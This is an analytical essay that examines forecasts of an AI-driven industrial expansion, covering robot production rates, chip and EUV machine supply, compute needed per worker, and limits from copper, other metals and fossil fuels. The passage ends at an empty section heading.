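The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in housing, offices, shops and hospitals that a fast-growing industrial economy would not need. Binder let the planner tear down these buildings and reuse some of the construction, machinery and electronics in them. This brought the first doubling of electricity forward by a few months at most, even when the planner could recover an unrealistically large fraction of what was in them.

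One reason is that people are using most of these buildings, so demolishing them would lower living standards. The other is that even empty houses are of little use to a factory builder. Letting people put off buying new cars and fridges made almost no difference either, because durable goods are less than 2% of consumption.

Forethought is more optimistic about reusing old capital and expects it to help robots multiply quickly at the start. Both views can be right. A car factory has much of what a robot factory needs, and Denain and Rivière cite Ford's Louisville plant, which took eight to ten months to convert to electric cars. But converting car factories does not add to the supply of electricity, which limits the first doubling in Binder's model.

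### How many robots factories could make

In Binder's model, the number of robots rises from almost none to 20 million in about four years and to hundreds of millions in eight, with plants running day and night. Denain and Rivière instead started from current factory output and asked how quickly it could grow.

For their 2030 estimates, they assume that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that buyers then want as many robots as they can get. The last two columns give yearly production rates by the end of 2030.

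| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable in 2030 | Plausible in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

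The six-month doubling time for humanoid robots is a poor guide to future growth. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots cannot yet do much useful work. The doubling time for four-legged robots is more reliable because companies buy them for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers now sell basic four-legged models for about $1,600, less than a tenth of what the American firm Boston Dynamics charges.

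Denain and Rivière based their upper estimates partly on wartime production. American production of fighter planes was growing by a quarter each year before the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during it. The United States took four years to build a full synthetic rubber industry almost from scratch. In the cases most like robots, a sudden rise in demand multiplied the annual growth factor of output by 1.4 to 2.2.

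They also found that the first part to run out would be the reducer. A reducer is a set of precise gears that slows a motor and increases its turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers each. But reducers do not need the clean rooms or extreme precision of chipmaking, and Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could produce 10 to 30 times as many by 2030 if demand were high enough.

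Factory space is less of a problem. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 people could build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

Binder compares his robot numbers with this study and finds them broadly consistent. They match only loosely, because his 20 million robots are for the United States alone, while the study covers world production. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people do all the work, and robots that helped build robots would speed up production after the first few years. Until then, a shortage of robots would still matter. At Binder's rate of four workers per robot, 20 million robots could replace about half the American workforce, but 2 million could replace only about 5%.

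### People working under AI direction

People would therefore do much of the building in the early years. Binder expects factories to employ more people during the boom, as investors bid up the price of machinery and owners restart idle plants. Forethought estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so AI systems could watch and advise them as they worked, and the systems would also coordinate large projects.

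The estimate multiplies three gains. Individual workers become twice as productive, better management triples output, and the number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI can do. The product is 12, which the note rounds to 10.

The evidence for the gain in individual productivity is that a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. To double output, AI would have to make nearly everyone as good as the best. That might be possible where the difference is mostly know-how, as in diagnosing a faulty pump. But on an assembly line, the speed of the line limits everyone's output. The note allows for AI taking people beyond today's best, but gives no evidence of how far.

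The threefold gain from management looks too high. It comes from comparing top firms with average ones, and top firms often have better equipment, which other firms can't get from advice. Binder compares American plants that use the same inputs and estimates a gain of only about 17%.

Doubling the number of manual workers is easier to imagine, because rich countries have so many office workers who could retrain, and AI could make training faster. But many accountants would not want to become welders, and those who did would need welding equipment.

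The shortage of machines is the main weakness of the estimate. Skilled and well-managed workers can't get more steel out of a furnace already running at full capacity. Binder's growth rates imply that running plants day and night, as in wartime, would raise their output by only 35–40%. For output to rise tenfold, each machine would also have to produce about seven times as much per hour, or people would have to spend years building more machines. The gain could be larger in work that needs little equipment, such as laying bricks.

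If individual productivity rose by half, longer hours added 35–40% and management added Binder's 17%, output would rise to about 2.4 times its present level, a more believable figure for industry as a whole. This would still speed up the change considerably, though part of the gain would come from the same extra shifts that cut Binder's first doubling from 4.3 to 2.4 years.

### The build-out in AI 2040

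The estimates above count years from the arrival of full automation. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that gives calendar dates. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI research and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, but they let industry expand very quickly.

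In the scenario, GDP is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. Governments limit growth to one doubling a year. They also confine the fastest-growing industry to special economic zones that all parties can monitor, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots, and companies' demand for more is so high that a permit for one costs around $200,000. By the later 2030s, people are living in apartment blocks built by robots.

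In the project's economic model, world GDP rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling about every 16 months. Growth starts more slowly in Binder's model, where electricity output takes 6.6 years to quadruple with investment of up to 50% of GDP and a six-month lag. If output then doubled every 14 to 20 months, it would reach about 16 to 30 times today's level by year ten. GDP and electricity are different measures, and the project's scenario includes years of invention by AI researchers, while Binder's model holds technology fixed. Even so, a 200-fold increase requires either a lot of help from new technology or an economy that has already changed its mix of industries by 2030.

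The robot numbers are also ambitious. Suppose world production of humanoids reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, and then doubled every ten months. Factories worldwide would make about 50 million in the next two years. The scenario may also count simpler machines as robots, which would make 80 million easier to reach.

AI Futures Project calls the economic model in its *Plan A* scenario "relatively scrappy" and Binder's series the best analysis it knows of how fast the number of robots could double. The scenario should therefore not count as separate evidence for fast growth.

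Several readers objected to the pace. One with long experience in industrial plants wrote that even folding sheet metal is "brutally difficult" for machine learning, and that permits and supplies would delay new factories for years. This reader expected that a robotics company founded today would not mature until about 2040. Another worried that investors might lose patience before AI earned enough to justify the spending.

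One author replied that AI companies are close to automating their own research, and that robots able to build mines and power plants would probably follow soon after. That is possible, but automating software research doesn't require machines that can work safely in mud or pour concrete. Forethought expects physical work to be automated later than mental work, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress in which robots can do every task in autonomous factories by 2030.

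Unreliable robots would delay the start of Binder's four-to-five-year change but would not lengthen it. Slow permits could lengthen it, because in the first years few owners would have applied well before they needed them, as they could once growth was steady. If full automation had already arrived, a loss of confidence among investors would cause less delay than one might expect. In Binder's simple model, with *g* at 0.6 and *k* at 3, a tenfold fall in investment from 13% to 1.3% of GDP delays the first doubling by less than four years.

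## How fast the output of chips and data centres can grow

Robots need AI to direct them, and that AI runs on chips. Binder's model includes chips, but it treats the factories that make them much like any other electronics plant. The most advanced chip factories take years to build and equip, and only one company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If chip output grew much more slowly than steel and machinery output, it could slow the growth of the rest of industry.

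### From quartz to server

Producers heat quartz with carbon in an electric furnace to get silicon that is about 99% pure. Chips need far purer silicon, so chemical plants turn the furnace silicon into a gas, distil the gas and let pure silicon build up on hot rods over several days. Wafer makers melt this pure silicon, slowly pull a single large crystal from it, saw the crystal into discs 30 centimetres across and polish them. A batch can go through all these steps in a few weeks.

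The longest stage takes place in the chip factory, or fab. Machines there build up the circuits in layers by coating the wafer, projecting a pattern onto it with light, etching away material and repeating these steps for the next layer. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps and about three months, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The Semiconductor Chokepoint*.

AI chips also need fast memory. Memory makers produce it on separate wafers by a similar process and stack it in layers. This takes at least as long as making the processor, but the two happen at the same time. Packaging plants then mount the processor and memory side by side on a common base, and server makers typically put eight of these packages in one machine. Packaging, assembly and testing add several more weeks, so turning quartz into a working server takes roughly half a year.

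Servers also need a building with power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of one to two years for a $3 billion data centre, and two to three years for a very large one or a power plant costing $10–30 billion. Companies can put up the building while chipmakers are still making the chips, so construction and chip production overlap.

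### Building a chip factory

Adding a chip factory takes much longer than passing a wafer through an existing one. An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung chip factory in the United States writes in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that a cutting-edge factory costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Companies working on the newest chips have then usually needed another one to two years to reach a good yield, which is the share of chips that work.

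Yield improves slowly because the steps affect one another in ways that nobody can fully simulate. A change at step 50 might cause defects at step 350, and engineers may wait months for a wafer to come out before they see the result. Some faults only appear when the factory is processing a thousand wafers a day. AI could analyse the defects much faster, but it would still have to wait for the wafers. But the one to two years apply to new manufacturing processes, and a company that copied a factory already working well should need less time.

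The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. The engineer says assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the factory. Buyers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery.

ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise that capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was considering another 30% increase in 2028, to about 110. By October, customers wanted so many machines that ASML was looking for ways to exceed the 2028 figure, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

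Chip output depends on all the machines in use, including those from earlier years. ASML's deliveries up to the end of 2026 add up to roughly 365 standard EUV machines. Adding 85 machines one year and 110 the next would increase the stock by a little under a quarter each year, and at that rate it would double in just over three years. Upgrades that let older machines process more wafers would make chip output grow somewhat faster.

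### How fast AI computing is growing

AI computing capacity has grown much faster than the stock of EUV machines. Researchers measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips, introduced in 2022, that would give the same performance. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, put the total at 20.2 million on 31 March.

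Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January that total capacity was doubling every seven months. According to more recent Epoch AI data, the capacity that companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. If these additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually double every nine months too, so the seven-month doubling probably won't last.

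The largest data centres have grown at a similar speed. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* records 80,000 H100-equivalents at the largest site in August 2024 and 690,000 in March 2026.

Output has grown this fast partly because the chip industry was already large. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, chipmakers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT came out in 2022, mostly for video games. A factory can switch from one chip design to another fairly easily, so companies could make many more AI chips without waiting for new factories. Newer designs also do more computing per wafer.

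Chipmakers can keep switching factories to AI chips only until AI takes up most of the advanced capacity. After that, growth has to come from more factories and better chips. If the stock of EUV machines grows by a quarter each year, better designs and higher yields would have to double the computing power produced per machine each year to keep total output growing 2.5-fold a year.

Power use has grown more slowly than computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* reports that the power used by OpenAI's computing fleet rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Over those two years, its computing capacity rose about 17-fold while its power use rose nine- to tenfold, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

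The Decoder reports that the chips Epoch AI counted worldwide require over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Tech Jack Solutions puts AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The higher figure probably includes cooling and other equipment as well as the chips. It is also close to New York State's peak demand, which Epoch AI uses as a comparison for the world's AI power capacity.

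### What is scarce in late 2026

Chips appear to be the tightest limit now. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced processors used for AI, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters in June that the company could not meet demand. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," he said (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

In September TSMC was building 13 factories in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). Over about six months, the company had nearly doubled its forecast of the equipment it would need, and a senior executive said its suppliers were unprepared. TSMC is also expanding its packaging plants (Shilov, *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, 2026).

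TSMC's revenue is on course to grow 44% in dollars in 2026, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026). The number of wafers has probably grown less, because some of the revenue growth could come from higher prices. Chen also reports that TSMC is making more use of its bargaining power, which could allow it to charge more.

Tech Jack Solutions says the main limit is moving from chips to money, power and sites. Money could well become harder to find because computing already accounts for most of AI companies' spending, as Epoch AI reported in February.

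But if power were already the tighter limit, customers would probably order fewer chips, because they couldn't run them all. Instead, some of ASML's customers have asked about machines for 2029 and even 2030. Suppliers have an interest in describing their products as scarce, but ASML is also spending money to expand, which suggests it believes the demand is real.

### How many workers one server could replace

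Whether a chip shortage would hold back industry depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder's estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from a server with eight H100 chips, which together can perform about 30 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at low numerical precision. Carlsmith's central estimate is that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second.

At that rate, one server could run 30 brains at once. A person works only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while a server can run all the time. Replacing one worker therefore takes 0.23 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on average, so one server could replace about 130 workers (30 ÷ 0.23).

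The calculation assumes that a server always runs at its rated speed, which real software rarely achieves. It also assumes that work can be spread evenly over day and night. If everyone needed their AI workers during the same office hours, one server could replace only about 30 people.

Binder values a worker's labour at about $70,000 a year, so a server that replaces 130 workers would do $9.1 million worth of work a year. At a cost of $425,000, it would pay for itself in about two and a half weeks on his figures, though he writes "about a week". It uses about 12 kilowatts of electricity, or 92 watts per worker replaced.

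By this measure, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in use in March 2026 would fill about 2.5 million such servers, already enough to replace some 330 million workers, more than twice the American workforce. AI has replaced far fewer workers than that. Today's software may need much more computing than a brain, or may be unable to do the work however much computing it has. Binder's figure is an estimate of what the hardware could do with good enough software.

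### Could chip output double every year?

A reader commenting on the first part of Binder's series suggested that advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital. The reader thought it could be tricky to double chip production every year with present technology, but doubted that this would prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion, and wanted someone to study the question properly.

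Binder, who comments as djbinder, replied that his calculation was about an economy already arranged for fast growth. He argued that chips are not a large part of the capital such an economy needs, even if they cost much more than he assumes, and that it can make up for longer construction times by starting more chip factories. The response was that this depends on whether a huge increase in spending can make up for long lead times in a very complex industry, and that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling even if they were not a problem in the first.

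The effect of lead times is easy to calculate. Suppose chip output doubles every year and a factory takes two years to build and fill with equipment. In two years, output has to be four times what it is now. Any factory that opens before then must already be under construction, so the industry needs three times its present capacity in unfinished factories. For a lead time of *T* years, the formula is:

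capacity under construction / capacity in use = 2^*T* − 1

If growth is 30% a year, 1.3 replaces the 2. For an industry that doubles yearly, the last column below shows the money tied up in unfinished factories relative to the cost of its working ones, assuming that builders spend at an even rate.

| Years to build and fill a factory | Under construction, doubling yearly | Under construction, growing 30% a year | Money tied up, doubling yearly |
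|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × capacity in use | 0.3 × | 0.4 × |
| 2 | 3 × | 0.7 × | 1.2 × |
| 3 | 7 × | 1.2 × | 2.4 × |
| 6 | 63 × | 3.8 × | 14 × |

Binder's reply holds up well with a two-year lead time. Unfinished factories would tie up slightly more money than working ones, so the chip industry would need a little over twice as much capital as it would with no delay. His fastest-growing economy could probably afford this, because electronics of every kind makes up only 6.4% of its output. At the slow end of the Samsung engineer's figures, building a factory takes four years and improving its yield takes another two. With that six-year lead time, chip factories would need 15 times as much capital as with no delay, and even a small industry would take up a large part of the economy.

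The table describes an industry that is already doubling every year, unlike today's chip industry. Spending on a new chip factory currently adds no output for at least two years. The factory also needs EUV machines, so ASML and its suppliers would have to expand first.

If ASML doubled its output every year from 2027, it would make 130 machines, then 260, 520 and 1,040. The stock of machines, starting from 365, would grow by 36% in the first year, 53% in the second, 69% in the third and 82% in the fourth. So even then, it would take more than four years before the world's capacity to print advanced chips came close to doubling each year.

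On Binder's central estimate, this delay would do little harm. After four doublings, American industry would need the equivalent of 2.4 billion workers, or about 150 million H100-equivalents. If total capacity doubles about every nine months, companies are now adding something like 19 million a year. Even if additions grew by only 24% a year, about as fast as the stock of EUV machines, the total would pass 150 million in a little over four years. In Binder's model, four doublings take nine or ten years. Training new models and answering people's questions would use some of this capacity, and chips bought now would wear out, but there would be several years to spare. After the fourth doubling, chip output would have to grow as fast as the rest of industry, and chipmakers would have had about a decade to prepare.

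Binder admits that he hasn't studied chips in detail and that a shortage could be hidden inside one of his larger sectors. This is a real weakness, because his data on capital cover only about 70 industries, so he treats a $20 billion chip factory as needing the same capital per dollar of output as a plant that assembles computers. He also assumes an average lag of one month for all equipment, but an EUV machine takes more than half a year to assemble and install.

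Another reader asked whether the worry was about the most advanced chips or chips in general. The reader wrote that it might be hard to make many more EUV machines quickly, but that increasing the output of older types of chip should be much easier. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, but even at five times 92 watts, computing for one worker would take less than half a kilowatt, compared with about one kilowatt for a robot body. ASML's plans give less support to the reader's idea. The company expects to make around 130 of its best older-type machines in 2026 and plans the same 30% increase for them as for EUV machines.

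The Samsung engineer makes the strongest case for slow growth. Even with capable humanoid robots and AI that can do all office work at ten times human speed, the engineer expects the growth of advanced chip capacity to rise only from 14% a year to about 17 or 18% over the next two to three years. The engineer thinks robots would add little because modern factories already run almost without people and need them mainly for repairs.

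That is a good reason to doubt that robots could get many more chips out of existing factories. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they could increase the number of factories, because robots could also pour the concrete, make the optics and assemble the machines. Most of the physical delays in the essay, such as the month concrete takes to harden, affect how soon each factory can open but don't limit how many companies can build at once. The engineer would change position if AI helped ASML go from making about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's own plan, which relies on human workers, reaches about 110 in two years. That is well short of the engineer's test, but EUV production would still grow faster than the essay's forecast for advanced chips with AI and robots.

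Sources also disagree about whether finding skilled workers would slow growth. The engineer thinks companies could train enough technicians within months or a couple of years. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a shortage of skilled people will limit chip manufacturing over the next decade, though they consider a significant expansion plausible. Full automation would remove the main limit they identify. But if the engineer is right, the delays come from physical constraints, and companies can only compensate by starting more factories earlier.

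### If AI needs a thousand times more computing

Binder qualified his reply by writing that if inefficient AI systems made computing cost a thousand times more, it could be "a strong drag on economic growth". A thousandfold increase is ten times the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, but Carlsmith was estimating what a brain does, and AI software could be much less efficient.

| | Central estimate | A thousand times more computing |
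|---|---|---|
| Workers replaced by one server | 130 | 0.13 |
| Cost of servers per worker replaced | $3,300 | $3.3 million |
| Electricity per worker replaced | 92 watts | 92 kilowatts |
| H100-equivalents to replace the American workforce | 9 million | 9 billion |

Each worker would then need almost eight servers, which would use as much electricity as about 70 average American homes. Replacing the whole American workforce would take around 14 terawatts, roughly four times the electricity that the world now generates. It would also require more than 450 times the AI computing capacity that existed in March 2026. If capacity doubled every nine months, companies would need between six and seven years to install that much, provided they could find the power.

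If each worker needed $3.3 million of servers, Binder's argument that chips are a small part of the capital would no longer hold. The United States has a little over $200,000 of capital per worker, so computing would become by far the largest part of the economy's capital, and total capital per worker would be about 15 times what it is now. Dividing a growth rate of 0.79 by 15 gives about 5% a year. Chips wear out faster than that, so an economy that relied on such workers could hardly grow at all.

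If AI needed far more computing than Binder estimates, the cost would limit how widely employers used it. He assumes that a server rents for about $140,000 a year, or $1,100 per worker on his central estimate. If AI needed about 65 times as much computing, the rent would equal the worker's $70,000. At a thousand times, it would be over $1 million, so companies would use AI only where one system could do the work of many people or where the work was extremely valuable.

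Binder expects that such high costs would not last long, because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability keeps falling. The cost would have to halve four times to fall from a thousand times to 65 times. Better chips alone would achieve this slowly, since OpenAI's figures imply that computing per watt rose by only about three-quarters in two years. Until the cost fell, most employers would keep their human workers, and the labour shortage would continue to limit growth.

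## Whether minerals and fuels would run short

*Mineral demand from AI data centers* (Amoah, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models demand for 20 materials up to 2035 and finds that most of the minerals AI needs go into bulk infrastructure. The quantities are modest so far. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) cites estimates that data centres could use more than half a million tonnes of copper a year by 2030, about 2% of world demand. An industry that doubled every year would also need metal for all its motors, cables and steel frames, and mines would have to supply most of it.

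### Reserves, resources and ore grade

Reserves are deposits that can be mined profitably today. Resources also include known or likely deposits that are not yet profitable to mine. The world has 980 million tonnes of copper in reserves, and mines produced 23 million tonnes in 2025, so reserves would last about 43 years at that rate.

Copper could last longer than 43 years, because reserves can grow when prices rise or methods improve. The US Geological Survey, or USGS (2026), treats reserves as an inventory that companies add to only as their business requires, since drilling costs money. But the 43-year figure assumes constant output. If output doubled every year, the same reserves would last about five years.

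The grade of an ore is the share of it that is metal. At a grade of 0.5%, a mine has to dig up and crush 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and at 0.25% it has to crush 400. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore assumes that the capital and energy needed to mine a tonne of metal are inversely proportional to the grade. Smelting costs the same whatever the original grade, because the mill first separates out a concentrate that is about 30% copper.

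Binder chose this rule partly because it lies between two published results. Fizaine and Court found in 2015 that halving the grade raises energy use by only about half, but their figure included smelting. Koppelaar and Koppelaar looked at mining and milling alone in 2016 and found a steeper rise, because mills must grind poor ore more finely to free the metal-bearing grains.

### Copper

Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes of copper. Binder writes that nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take roughly another 800 million tonnes. If a third of the extracted copper had ended up in landfill, about 530 million tonnes would be enough.

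The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, as companies have used up the richest deposits. Binder used surveys of known deposits to estimate how much further the average grade would fall if the economy grew and used copper in the same proportions as today.

| Size of economy | Copper mined in total (million tonnes) | Grade of the ore being added | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
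|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 1,600 | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 4,000 | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 8,000 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The last row is too optimistic. Binder writes only that total extraction would exceed 5,000 million tonnes, but ten times 800 million is 8,000 million. According to USGS (2026), identified deposits held 1,500 million tonnes of unmined copper in 2015, and undiscovered deposits probably held another 3,500 million. Adding the 600 million tonnes that miners had already extracted gives 5,600 million, enough for an economy about seven times the present size. At one doubling a year, the economy would grow from seven to ten times its present size in six months.

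Mining copper at grades below about 0.1% would be much harder. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals occur in two different forms. Ore contains separate grains of copper minerals, which mills can float away from the crushed rock. In ordinary rock, scattered copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, and miners would have to break down the whole rock chemically to get them out. According to Binder, this takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Skinner thought there was little copper between the two forms, so miners could not move gradually from one to the other.

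Bountiful Energy (2017), a blog, quotes the chemist Ugo Bardi's estimate of the energy needed to extract copper from ordinary rock, which contains about 25 grams of copper per tonne. Breaking down a kilogram of rock takes around 10 megajoules, and a kilogram of copper requires 40 tonnes of rock, so extracting it would take 400 gigajoules, about 10,000 times the present amount. Producing today's 23 million tonnes a year this way would use around 290 terawatts, or 16 times the world's present energy use.

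Long before that, industry would switch to aluminium. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large. On Binder's figures, a kilogram of aluminium takes about twice as much energy to make as a kilogram of copper. Since half a kilogram of aluminium can replace a kilogram of copper, the switch would take almost no extra energy, and its main effect would be bulkier electrical equipment.

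### Other metals

Iron and aluminium are too common to have such a barrier. Iron ores range from 30% to 65% iron, so even the poorest contain almost half as much as the best. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and producers could extract it from clay if they ran out of bauxite, the usual ore. The main difficulty in making aluminium would be electricity, since smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours.

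Iron ore resources total 800 billion tonnes, or about 320 years of mining at the present rate. Binder calls iron "geologically unconstrained at any plausible scaling factor", which is reasonable for an economy ten times the present size. But if mining doubled every year, the ore would last less than eight years. Industry would then have to use ordinary rock, which is about 5% iron. By the inverse rule, this would take six times as much digging per tonne of iron as the poorest ores mined today.

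The table gives Binder's estimates of how much more capital mining would need per tonne of metal, assuming no new technology and no substitution.

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | – |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | – |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Nodules on the sea floor |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Cobalt-free batteries |
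| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Weaker magnets |
| Iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Other ways to make hydrogen |

Dysprosium helps the magnets in powerful electric motors work at high temperatures. It occurs mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions, so to get one tonne of it, a miner has to process 50 to 100 tonnes of the mixture and may have no buyer for the rest. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, which would be a serious drawback in a robot's arm.

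The nickel on the sea floor is in potato-sized lumps that lie loose at depths of 4 to 6 kilometres. One region of the Pacific holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the reserves on land. As of 2025 no company was mining the lumps commercially, mainly because the International Seabed Authority had not finished writing the rules.

### The metal in existing buildings and machines

Elhacham and colleagues estimated in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (2020) that everything people have built and still use weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Most of this is concrete, gravel and brick. Metals make up only a few per cent, and copper, at 800 million tonnes, makes up less than 0.1 per cent.

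Scrap copper is far purer than ore, so industry would want it, but the supply is small compared with what growth would require. If demolition crews recovered a tenth of all the copper in use, the 80 million tonnes would cover a tenth of the copper needed for the first doubling, a twentieth for the second and a fortieth for the third. Even stripping every building and machine in the world would yield less than a fifth of the copper that USGS estimates is still in the ground. This fits Binder's finding that reusing old buildings would speed up the first doubling by a few months at most.

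### Materials for solar power

In the fourth part of his series, Binder designed a solar power system that uses as little material as possible. Its panels are thin plastic films that last one year, and its batteries store energy in iron. He calculated how much of each element the system would need at four sizes. The smallest, 18 terawatts (TW), roughly matches the world's present energy use. The largest, 6,000 TW, or 6 petawatts (PW), would cover all the land on Earth with panels. Amounts are in millions of tonnes.

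| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | – |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | – |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 |
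| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | at least 7,500,000 |

Caesium and iodine would run short first, at 60 to 70 TW, less than two doublings from today. Producers could get iodine from seawater at a higher cost. Caesium would be harder to find, but only the light-absorbing layer needs it, and Binder thinks a design without it should be possible.

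Tin reserves would run out at a little under 500 TW and nickel reserves at about 540 TW. Binder mentions tin but not nickel. Nearly all the nickel is in the batteries, so a different type of battery would avoid most of the nickel shortage.

His table does not support his claim that copper would begin to run short only once panels covered most of the land. The system would use up copper reserves at about 1.1 PW, when panels covered less than a fifth of the land. To cover nearly all of it, industry would also have to find and mine nearly all the undiscovered copper, or switch to aluminium cables.

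The panels' short life makes recycling important. If the system doubled every year and nobody recycled old panels, cables or batteries, miners would have to extract about twice the amounts in the table, and each shortage would come one doubling earlier. Once growth stopped, industry would have to replace the whole system every year, which would require recycling almost everything.

Even so, power supply would account for little of the demand for copper. The 18 TW system would need only about as much copper as the world now mines in eight months. If engineers kept using copper as they do now, other machines and buildings would use up the world's copper long before power supply did, when the economy reached about seven times its present size.

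### Oil, gas and coal

Copper stays in a machine and people can recover it later, but most oil gets burned. Binder estimates the oil needed for growth from the amount used to build what exists today. The world has used 1,572 billion barrels and can probably recover about 1,500 billion more. Because about a quarter of world output goes into investment, and the industries that make capital goods use more energy per dollar than average, he estimates that about a third of the oil used so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into the buildings and machines that now exist.

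An economy four times the present size would need three more sets of buildings and machines. Each set would take 500 billion barrels of oil, so the three together would use all the oil that is left. This is the basis for Binder's statement that a fourfold economy would largely exhaust oil reserves.

Transport, plastics and heating would also use oil during the expansion. Binder puts the total with these uses included at 700 to 1,000 billion barrels for each set, and the oil would then run out when the economy was 2.5 to 3 times its present size. His appendix rounds this down to about twofold. The difference hardly affects the date, since going from 2.5 times to four times takes less than one doubling. Oil would also get expensive before it ran out, because producers in the Middle East break even at about $27 a barrel and those in the Arctic at about $90.

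One commenter objected that industry relies less on oil than on other fuels to make capital goods, and that companies already turn coal and gas into oil commercially. Binder replied that his limit applies only to today's production methods. An oil shortage would therefore push industry towards electric trucks and synthetic fuels, which would slow growth somewhat but not stop it.

Natural gas would last longer. The world has used only 16% of its recoverable gas, and building an economy ten times the present size would bring that to 88%.

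Coal is more plentiful still, with resources of over 10,000 billion tonnes. Binder estimates that building the present economy took 130 billion tonnes, so an economy ten times as large would need another 1,170 billion. Burning that much would release roughly 2.7 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. This would warm the planet by more than 1°C on top of the warming so far, on the usual estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes and not counting coal burned for other purposes. Binder calls burning coal on a large scale catastrophic and expects industry to turn to solar or nuclear power, which would slow growth. But this limit depends on governments, because a country that wanted to grow faster could still burn its coal.

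### How much costlier mining would slow growth

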